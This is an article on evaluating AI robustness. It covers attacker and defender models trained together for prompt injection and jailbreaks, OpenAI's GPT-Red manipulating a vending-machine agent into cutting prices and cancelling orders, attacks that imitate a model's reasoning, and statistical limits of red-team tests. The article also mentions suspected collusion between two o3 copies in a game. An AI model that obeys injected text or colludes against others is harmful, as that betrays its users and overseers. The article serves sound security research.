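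First, an attacker is trained to break a frozen model, with a bonus for strategies that its earlier attacks don't already cover. The developers save every successful attack and then train the defender on them, rewarding it for rejecting the injection, finishing the user's task and giving reasons that relate to that task. The attacker isn't trained again against the new defender, so this is alternating training with one turn for each side.

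He and colleagues tested the result with six adaptive attacks from outside the training procedure. Each succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates against the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. Before training RETA, they had also tested seven existing defences on one of these models. On average, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

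The low averages come from only 40 cases per model, because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive. The researchers chose these cases from those known to be vulnerable. Six attacks on 40 cases make 240 trials per model, and the reported averages match 7 successes on one model and 9 on the other. If each success came from a different case, an attacker who could try all six methods would break 17.5% of the cases on the first model and 22.5% on the second. The true figures are lower if several attacks broke the same cases. The share of cases that at least one attack can break is more informative about the worst case than the average over attacks.

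All six attacks are automated and work without access to the model's weights. RETA's results would be more convincing if they also held up in a contest with human attackers, since people broke every case in the subset where Nasr's automated search broke 69%. Still, an outside search that adapts to the defence is a much harder test than the fixed attacks that MetaSecAlign had passed.

### Two jointly trained models meet outside attackers

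AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, trains separate attacker and defender models at the same time, while Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues, trains one model in both roles. Paulus and colleagues froze defenders trained with both methods and attacked them with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

The tests used three outside attacks, PAIR, TAP and GCG, and the attacker that AdvGame had trained alongside its defender. In PAIR and TAP, a language model repeatedly rewrites a request in readable language. GCG uses the defender's gradients to build a string of text that is often unreadable. AdvGame's attacker wrote ten prompts for each request without seeing the defender's replies, and a request counted as a success if any of the ten worked. The table gives the attack success rates.

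| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

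On Qwen, AdvGame's attacker succeeded 11.3% of the time against the defender it was trained with, while GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against the same defender. Testing with only AdvGame's attacker would have underestimated the defender's worst case by more than half. That attacker still broke the original Qwen model 55.6% of the time, so the AdvGame defender had learned to resist it.

That resistance carried over to other readable attacks. PAIR and TAP were not used in training, yet they did slightly worse than AdvGame's own attacker against the Qwen defender. GCG did better because it can produce unreadable text, which the training attacker had been penalised for writing. Paulus and colleagues deliberately excluded unreadable attacks and suggest catching them with a separate filter. The AdvGame defender is far more robust than Self-RedTeam's if such a filter works, but about equally vulnerable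 to GCG without one.

Some of the improvement on Llama may come from more frequent refusals. The AdvGame version complied with 69.9% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in one test set, down from 98.8% for the original model. On Qwen, compliance fell only from 100% to 94.4%, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the results there.

Liu and colleagues themselves tested Self-RedTeam against attacks from outside its training. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training cut the success rate of PAIR from 30.5% to 18.5% and of AutoDAN, an optimisation method, from 55.5% to 33.6%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 88% to 80%. The training game consisted of one prompt and one reply, so the defender had no practice against attacks that build up gradually. A different judge scored X-Teaming, which may account for part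 of its higher success rate.

PAIR's success rate also differs between the two papers. Liu and colleagues report 18.5%, while Paulus and colleagues measured 37.2% on a Self-RedTeam version of Qwen that its developers had supplied. Paulus and colleagues also report a higher rate for the original model, so the difference probably comes at least partly from how they ran or scored the attack. Both papers show that the training helped, but their success rates can't be compared directly.

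### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

A developer could avoid much of the complexity of joint training by leaving the attacker fixed. Paulus and colleagues trained a defender against an attacker that had learned only to produce correctly formatted prompts, then tested the defender on saved attacks from three collections. The attacks succeeded 5.1%, 16.6% and 15.0% of the time, compared with 4.7%, 8.5% and 10.3% for a defender trained against an attacker that kept learning.

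The learning attacker helped, but other training choices mattered more. On the second collection, the rate rose from 8.5% to 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs. It rose to 49.5% when the researchers generated training examples with the latest model instead of a running average of recent ones. Much of a jointly trained model's robustness may therefore come from details unrelated to the attacker.

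Self-play's advantage over training on fixed attacks was smaller in the version that Liu and colleagues recommend, which also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. On one set of adversarial prompts, the gap in harmful replies shrank from 24 percentage points to 13. On another set, the recommended version did about as well with fixed attacks (10.4%) as with self-play (10.6%).

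### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues applied joint training at a much larger scale. They started the attacker, GPT-Red, from GPT-5.5 and trained it with a varied group of defenders based on OpenAI's earlier models. Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The system picks a task, its files and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as in a web page or an email, and gives the attacker a goal and some information about the task.
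3. The attacker tries out ideas on the defender and submits one attack. The system discards the trial runs.
4. A check rejects attacks that break the rules, and the attacker gets no reward for them.
5. The system inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue its task from that point.
6. The system scores whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task.
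7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The researchers studied this method in smaller experiments before the main run. In one, they trained defenders against three attackers: a fixed language model, the same kind of model that could also query the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. However, robustness was measured largely on attacks that OpenAI's automated attackers had produced, many of them through similar training, so the test may favour the defender trained against a learning attacker.

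They also checked for cycling by testing saved attackers against saved defenders from different points in a run. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every saved defender, including the old ones. This is good evidence that the attacker was gaining skill and not just forgetting one attack as it learned the next.

An attacker trained alone against an unchanging defender did better against that defender, did worse against others, and was more likely to settle on a few strategies. Wallace and colleagues mention this without giving figures, but it agrees with what Liu and colleagues found when they trained an attacker alone.

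Self-play against a single defender had a similar problem. In early experiments, the attacker often ended up using a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders, each resistant to different attacks, it had to find out what would work on each one. In one run with nine frozen defenders, the researchers took attacks that had worked on one defender and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders.

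The finished GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest and succeeded in more of them than the human contestants had. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got the agent to cut a price, order an expensive item to sell cheaply and cancel another customer's order. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

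### What the GPT-5.6 results show

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 separately from the defenders in their self-play, on a wide range of ordinary and safety tasks that included attacks written by GPT-Red. They had used weaker versions of GPT-Red in the same way for each main model since GPT-5.2. Over several product releases, they have thus alternated between training the attacker and training the defender, with each new attacker facing models that earlier attackers had helped to train.

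In one of several tests of GPT-5.6, GPT-Red attacked the model in the contest scenarios, which the researchers had kept out of training, and succeeded less than 4% of the time. The rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. The test left out the additional protections around a deployed product, so a real attacker would probably find the complete system harder to break.

The 4% is an average over attempts, so a persistent attacker could do better, especially if the successes were spread over many scenarios. Attacks also succeeded more often in other tests of GPT-5.6. The researchers sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on types of task they had left out of training, including all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Errors in grading explain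 some of the failures, but the strongest saved attacks evidently still succeeded much more than 4% of the time.

The largest improvement was against attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, so that it may mistake the attacker's text for its own thoughts. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The attacks came from an earlier run in which an OpenAI attacker had specialised in them, and GPT-Red uses the same type of attack. The result shows that training can nearly eliminate a known weakness, but it is weaker evidence about types of attack that neither attacker has discovered.

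The comparison also does not isolate the effect of GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 had received substantial robustness training, but not on attacks from a strong automated attacker. GPT-5.6 is also several versions newer and differs in other ways. The smaller experiments make it likely that GPT-Red's attacks contributed a good part of the gain. OpenAI would have to train GPT-5.6 both with and without those attacks to measure their contribution.

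The tests least dependent on GPT-Red use attacks written by people. GPT-5.6 resisted all the saved attacks from the 2025 contest, after the researchers corrected one grading error. But these attacks were static and written for earlier models, and old attacks can be much less effective against a new target. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large contest as evidence of significant barriers to transferring attacks between open-source and frontier models.

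### The attacker that is missing

Wallace and colleagues do not report training an attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could learn from its queries during each attack, but its weights were trained against models no newer than GPT-5.5. The results therefore support the claim that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red much better than its predecessors did, but they give only a lower bound on what a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 could achieve.

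OpenAI's experiments suggest that the missing test could matter, since an attacker that trained against one fixed model became especially good at beating it. The AdvGame results also suggest this, because the most successful attack on that defender used text that the attacker it trained with had avoided. Neither result shows how far above 4% a new attacker would get against GPT-5.6.

One useful test would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and train an attacker against it alone, starting from a model that had never learned from GPT-Red. Another would be to give human attackers live access and time to adapt. OpenAI could also run a gradient attack, which requires the model's weights. Outsiders without the weights could still use a black-box search like the one in *AutoDojo*, which requires only feedback on whether each attack worked.

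## What can be concluded when the attack fails

If a new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 never succeeds, the model may be robust, or the attacker may be weak. An evaluator can rule out some reasons for the failure and estimate how often similar attacks would work, but showing that no permitted attack would work takes a different kind of evidence.

### Why attacks fail

Besides a robust defender, there are six common explanations for a failed attack. The table applies them to the email assistant.

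| Explanation | Example | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak optimiser | The attacking model cannot write a convincing email | Attack a defender with a known weakness |
| Misleading gradients | The search follows the model's gradients, which lead away from a working attack | Compare with attacks that don't use gradients |
| Local optimum | The attacker keeps polishing one kind of email when another kind would work | Use several starting points and attack families, and train a fresh attacker |
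| Small budget | The search stops after 100 queries but would have succeeded after 1,000 | Plot success against compute |
| Narrow threat model | The test covers emails, but a calendar invitation would work | Repeat the test with wider access |
| Judge that misses successes | The assistant leaks the message in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise | Read a sample of the failures by hand |

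An evaluator can also run the attack on a small version of the task and compare its result with that of an exact best response, as Timbers and colleagues did in poker. The difference shows the combined effect of the first four problems but not which one is responsible. Other comparisons can point to one cause. In Go, for example, attackers did far better against AlphaZero once they trained with a curriculum, so their earlier failures came mostly from the search.

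The last two explanations differ from the others. If the threat model is too narrow, the attack really does fail, and the mistake is to claim robustness beyond that threat model. If the judge misses successes, the attack has worked and nobody has noticed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes a similar error in many widely used attacks on image classifiers. These attacks alter an image over many steps and return the last version, even if it fails and an earlier one succeeded. Scoring every version avoids this.

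### Misleading gradients

Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which changing the image raises the classifier's loss fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the images that fool the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens. Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Others add randomness, so a single gradient reflects only one random draw. A third group repeats a computation many times, which can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

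An attacker can work around defences that use rounding, randomness or repeated computation. With rounding, the attacker runs the real defence to get the classifier's answer but calculates the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough over many steps. With randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. With repeated computation, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of another variable so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the repeated steps.

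Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at a 2018 machine-learning conference as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues showed no sign of obfuscated gradients and kept 47% accuracy under attack.

The paper lists five warning signs that a gradient attack is not working properly:

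- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with full access.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit.
- Random guessing finds successful changes that the gradient attack missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

In each case, an attack does worse than it should, given its advantages. Similarly, if an attacker targeting the email assistant succeeds less often when given more queries or information, it is not using them well.

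Even a small difference in accuracy can be a warning that an attack is failing. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a test in which a one-step attack with full access to a classifier reduced its accuracy to 14.04%, while the same attack using gradients from a separately trained copy reduced it to 13.22%. The full-access attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much, but it was failing on images where the loss was nearly zero and the gradient gave no meaningful direction.

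An attack can also be weak without showing any of the five signs. Researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not depend on obfuscated gradients, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample. Gradient attacks can get stuck even without obfuscation. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) examined how much an adversarially trained classifier's output changed on images where attacks had failed. If the classifier were robust on those images, its output should barely have changed. The changes varied widely, so robustness alone couldn't explain the failures.

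AI agents that write attacks can fail for more mundane reasons. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked agents to break image-classifier defences, using the defence's code and 1,000 images. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level. The benchmark has 51 defences from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, where published defences were rewritten to be easy to analyse.

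The most successful agent on the real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. Of the other 40, it failed to get 20 running in a usable form and could not compute gradients for another nine. For nine more, it computed gradients but could not turn them into a working one-step attack. The last two resisted only the final, many-step attack. When obfuscated gradients stopped that attack, the agent never found the right fix. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks.

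These failures are weak evidence about how robust the defences are. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course's defences but only 13% of those in real code. The two sets contain different defences, but messy code probably explains much of the gap. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably break more of the same defences. An evaluator who uses an agent as the attacker should check the agent's logs to see whether it ever ran a working attack.

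### Planting a weakness

The most direct way to test an attack is to run it against a defender it should be able to beat. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build such a defender from almost any image classifier.

The researchers start with one image and the largest change the threat model allows. They generate some altered copies well within this limit and others exactly at it. They then replace the classifier's last layer and train only the new one to tell the two groups apart. If it separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is a successful attack on the new classifier, because the change is permitted and the copy gets a different label from the original image. The researchers then run the original attack on the new classifier, and repeat all this for other images.

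Testers who plant a weakness to check the attack also try random changes, using about as many attempts as the attack does. If random changes succeed nearly as often, the planted weakness is too easy to find, and the test provides little evidence about how well the attack works.

The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious problems in the evaluations of the other two and broke those defences with stronger attacks. The stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test.

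Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, and an attack could pass the first test while ignoring the detector. The researchers therefore add a second test, in which the attack has to find an image that both changes the label and triggers the detector. An attack that can find both images the detector accepts and images it rejects must be taking the detector into account.

If an attack fails these tests, its failure against a defence is no evidence that the defence is robust, though the defence may be. An attack that passes meets only a minimum standard, since the real weakness may be harder to find than the planted one. A developer who plants a flaw in a copy of the email assistant also has to judge how hard the flaw is to find. It should be harder to find than a flaw triggered by every polite request, which any attacker would find, but easier than one that needs a secret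 20-digit number, which no attacker would find.

### Plotting success against compute

Even a good attack can fail because it stops too soon. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, point out that a success rate after a fixed number of queries counts all queries equally, although one step of a gradient attack can take far more computation than trying a ready-made template. They estimate how many arithmetic operations the target, attacker and judge models perform, and plot the share of requests for which the attack has succeeded against the average computation used.

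If this curve is still rising at the end of the test, the attack would probably succeed on more requests with a larger budget. If it has levelled off, this attack may have reached its limit, but another attack might do better.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten language models with GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, an attack that picks from eight ready-made templates. They gave each attack up to ten steps per request and repeated each test with ten random seeds. The table shows success rates after ten steps on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench for two versions of a small model. One version, SafeRL, had extra safety training by reinforcement learning.

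| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% |

An evaluator who used only GCG would have concluded that the ordinary model resisted almost two thirds of the requests, although PAIR succeeded on nearly all of them. The same evaluator would have concluded that safety training made the model much worse, even though it helped against PAIR. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the safety training used natural-language attacks, whereas GCG produces unusual strings of text.

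The attack budget can also change which model appears more robust. Under PAIR, the ordinary model was more robust at small budgets and SafeRL at larger ones, so an evaluator who tested at only one budget could have reached either conclusion.

A model that resists an attack requiring a lot of computation may not resist one that requires little. To break half the requests, GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as against the half-billion-parameter version. JailBroken needed only 2.8 times as much against the larger model as against the smaller one, and still broke 94% of requests against the larger model within ten steps.

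In another test, the researchers optimised GCG's text on one model and used it against Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%. They conclude that the quality of the text and the target's robustness limit the success rate, and that more computation would not raise it. This may be true of the transferred text, but the test doesn't show how often GCG would succeed if run directly on Qwen3-8B. Ten steps is also very few for GCG, which starts with 20 placeholder tokens and changes them one at a time, so at least half are still unchanged at the end.

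The attacks in this study did not adapt to particular defences, and the judge model may have made errors, so these curves probably lie below the worst case. The evaluator should also train several fresh attackers from different starting models and seeds, especially if the defender was trained jointly with an attacker. If one succeeds much more often than the rest, the search is unreliable and another attacker might do even better.

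### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose the attacker passes all these checks and still never succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The standard 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3/n. No success in 300 attempts gives an upper bound of about 1% per attempt, and none in 3,000 gives about 0.1%.

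A success rate of 0.1% can still be dangerous. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>). A test with 3,000 attempts and no successes can't rule out that rate.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how much can be concluded from such results for tests of different sizes. The table gives the chance that a test finds no successful attack when attempts succeed at the rate in the first column.

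| True success rate per attempt | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first size is that of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second is that of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed.

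Kaur also assesses how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind by comparing its probability at a given failure rate with its probability at half that rate. With 520 attempts, a clean result has a 0.5% chance if the failure rate is 1% and a 7.4% chance if it is 0.5%, so it shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

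The paper concludes that existing benchmarks can provide good evidence about common failures but are far too small for rare ones. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean results cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate. Kaur assumes these failure rates instead of measuring them and acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. The calculation is still useful because an evaluator can do it before the test to find out whether a clean result would be informative.

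All these figures assume independent attempts. If 300 attempts come from 12 templates with 25 variations each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction treats them as equivalent to about 88 independent attempts. The upper bound then rises from 1% to roughly 3%.

Trials are harder to count when an attack is adaptive. Kaur counts a search of 100 queries, each based on the reply to the last, as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a new seed or operator and no shared information. By this count, 3,000 queries might be 30 trials, and the upper bound on the attack's success rate would be about 10% per search.

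A failed search can be much more informative than a single failed prompt. Kaur gives an invented example in which a search breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the search fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. Getting the same increase from individual prompts would take about 4,400 in a row without a failure by the model, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. But if the search breaks 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, the factor is only 1.5. A failed attack can therefore be weak evidence even when the attack has a high success rate.

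An evaluator can estimate the first percentage by attacking a model known to be unsafe, which is the same idea as planting a weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks on these models succeed. The second percentage is harder to estimate because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

The bound covers only attempts generated in the same way as those in the test. It limits the attacker's average success rate, not the success rate of the best possible attack. Suppose an attacking model writes a certain kind of email once in 10,000 attempts, and that kind always works. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 attempts will not include one. With no successes, the evaluator would report an upper bound of 0.1%, yet a person who knew to write that kind of email would succeed on the first try.

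### A Liar's Poker player under attack

The game-playing program Solly shows how to weigh an attack that does only moderately well. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues trained it by self-play on a small version of Liar's Poker (*Beyond Reasoning*, 2025). Each player has three private digits between 1 and 3. Players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands, and each bid must be higher than the last. When all the other players challenge a bid, the bidder can raise it once or have everyone reveal their digits.

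The researchers froze Solly at different points in its training and trained a new attacker against each version for a million steps. In the three-player game, where the attacker faced two copies of Solly, it won about 1 unit per round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones. An attacker that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. In the two-player game, the attacker won 0.12 units per hand from Solly, with a standard error of 0.03.

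The later versions were clearly harder for this attacker to exploit. But the attacker was a small neural network with three layers of 64 units, and a better one might have won much more. Dewey and colleagues found that a network with layers four times as large did no better, which is evidence that the small one was enough. Their other argument, that a small network is enough because freezing Solly turns the game into a single-player problem, is weak, since single-player problems can also be very hard.

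That result makes it unlikely that the network was too small. However, the larger attacker used the same type of learning algorithm and could have stopped improving at the same point, so Dewey and colleagues rightly call their score a lower bound.

They do not report an exact best response, although one may be feasible to compute in the two-player game, where six digits in play and three possible values allow only 18 different bids. An exact best response would show how much of the available winnings the learned attacker had missed. It would be a useful but imperfect guide to the three-player game, which has around 10<sup>17</sup> states.

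The three-player test also has a narrow threat model, because only one player tries to exploit Solly. Two opponents working together might win more. Solly lost slightly overall when it played against two copies of OpenAI's o3 model, and the researchers suspected a subtle form of collusion because both copies used the same strategy.

### What would give an upper bound

Failed attacks can't put an upper limit on the worst case, but two other methods can. One is to compute the attacker's best response exactly, which is possible only in small games. The other is to prove that no attack within a stated set can succeed. Researchers call such a proof a certificate, and most certificates cover small changes to a classifier's input.

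Interval bound propagation follows every permitted version of an image through the network at once. At each layer, it calculates the lowest and highest values each unit could take. If the lowest possible score for one label is above the highest score for every other label, no permitted change can alter the label the network chooses. The method requires a lot of computation for large networks and works only with certain network designs.

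Randomised smoothing, which labels an image by a vote over noisy copies, also provides a certificate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p<sub>A</sub> a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, and p<sub>B</sub> an upper bound on the runner-up's. The label stays the same for any change smaller than

r = (σ/2) × [Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>)],

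where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function and r is the straight-line distance between the two images. For example, if σ is 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> is 0.9 and p<sub>B</sub> is 0.1, then r is 0.64. Because the shares come from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high probability but not certainty.

On test images with known labels, certificates and attacks together give a range for the worst-case error rate. If attacks make the classifier wrong on 30% of the images, and it is both correct and certified on 55%, that rate is between 30% and 45%.

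Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate shows that the label would stay the same under small changes to the input, not that the label is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label would get a certificate for all of them. An image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate for the wrong label. An attacker who can see the certificates may use them to work out where to search for a successful attack.

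The objection about wrong labels matters most after release, when nobody has checked the correct answers. It does not undermine an upper bound calculated on test images with known labels. In both cases, a certificate covers only the set of changes it was calculated for.

If a small colour image is made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 and an attacker changes every number by the same amount, the total distance is that amount multiplied by √3,072 (about 55). The certificate with r = 0.64 therefore covers changes of up to about 0.012 in every number. *AutoAdvExBench* allows changes of up to 0.031 for images of this size, so most of the range its attackers may use is outside the guarantee. Rotating the image slightly could also produce a change too large for the certificate to cover.

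Cullen and colleagues accept that even a limited guarantee can improve security, but they worry that users will mistake it for complete protection and neglect other safeguards.

A useful set of permitted changes is harder to define for the email assistant, because a stranger can write any text. An upper bound is more likely to come from a rule outside the language model. For example, the mail program could refuse to send anything to an address the user has not approved. If the program enforces this rule correctly and the attacker cannot change the list of approved addresses, no email can make the assistant forward messages to an unapproved one. This guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as a misleading summary or a message deleted by mistake.

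## What can be concluded when the attack succeeds

A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one. If a stranger's email makes the fixed assistant forward private messages, then the assistant can fail in this way, even if the optimiser was weak or the budget small. The evaluator can demonstrate the failure by sending the email again. The result is harder to interpret when someone uses it to rank two systems or to predict what will happen to a deployed product.

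### What one success proves

A valid success proves that a failure exists within the threat model and that it can be found with no more resources than the evaluator used. If a search finds a damaging email after 2,000 queries and $50 of computing, finding a failure requires at most that much. A typical search may require more, because this one may have been lucky, so a fair estimate of the typical effort includes the runs that found nothing and the researchers' time. Sending the same email to a second victim costs almost nothing.

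How much an attack's computing requirements matter depends on who is likely to attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that if a cluster of GPUs can break a defence in 24 hours, the defence isn't secure in the way encryption is. They accept that weaker defences can be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

One successful attack is weak evidence of how often the system fails. Suppose a model gives one harmful reply in a test of 520 prompts. By Kaur's method, this result multiplies the odds of a 0.5% failure rate, relative to 1%, by about seven, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. The same reply is strong evidence that the model can fail this way. If the test procedure would report a reproducible failure by mistake only 1% of the time, finding one makes the odds that the model can fail 100 times higher.

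### Successes that don't count

A success is valid only if the attacker stayed within the threat model, the judge scored the result correctly, and the outcome was the harm the evaluator cares about. If an attacker succeeds by rewriting the user's standing instructions, that doesn't show what a stranger can do by email. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red no reward for attacks that broke its rules.

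Some tests substitute a harmless goal for the real harm. In the tests of StruQ, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, the attacker's goal was to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. Success proves that an outsider can take control of the reply, but not that the outsider could also make an assistant send private mail.

Other tests include requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The original study reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented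 them as evidence of weak safeguards.

Judges make mistakes too, and a longer search is more likely to find one. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. A single attempt would almost never produce a false success, but an attacker that makes 10,000 attempts and keeps any that the judge flags is almost certain to get one. The reported attack success rate could therefore be close to 100% even though the model never failed. These false successes can happen by chance, but if the search uses the judge's scores to decide what to try next, the attacker can also learn to fool the judge.

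*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured this problem with 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, kept the replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, these judges did little better than chance. For example, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of one Llama model's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

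These accuracies would be higher for a random sample of replies, because the researchers had already removed the obvious refusals. But flagged replies are the ones counted as successes in an attack success rate. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a request, had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

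Adding more judges may not solve the problem, because on some requests the four judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, also reports that the choice of template for a judge's instructions can by itself change the judge's robustness to manipulation by up to 40 percentage points.

An evaluator can use a separate judge for the final scoring and have people read a sample of the successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 40% of flagged replies are really harmful, one flagged reply leaves a 60% chance that the attack hasn't worked. With five flagged replies, that chance falls to about 8% if the judge's errors are independent, though errors on the same request often won't be.

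The human labels also depend on a definition. The labellers in this study counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the code it wrote wouldn't run. That rule is sensible for testing whether a model refuses, but it would overstate the danger in a test of how much the reply helps a criminal.

### Why 20% and 5% may not rank two systems

Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time on system X and 5% of the time on system Y. Both figures are lower bounds on the worst-case success rate, so the true worst cases could be 25% for X and 60% for Y if the attack happened to suit X. To establish that Y has the better worst case, the evaluator would need an upper bound below 20% on Y's worst-case rate, for example from a certificate. Without one, the evaluator can say only that X did worse against this attacker at this budget.

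Even that limited claim can be wrong if the two rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from a comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. One attack, which varies the settings used to sample replies, had a reported success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG. But the first attack's rate was based on the best of 392 replies to each request, whereas GCG's was based on one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies will include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time.

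They then tested repetition without any attack, sending each unmodified request to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times with the randomness of its replies set high. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate, but most of that jailbreak's measured success could have come from repeated attempts.

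Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate for a single attempt is

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α),

where t is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On one system it catches 76% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the other, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. The systems are equally robust, but one appears 14 points worse.

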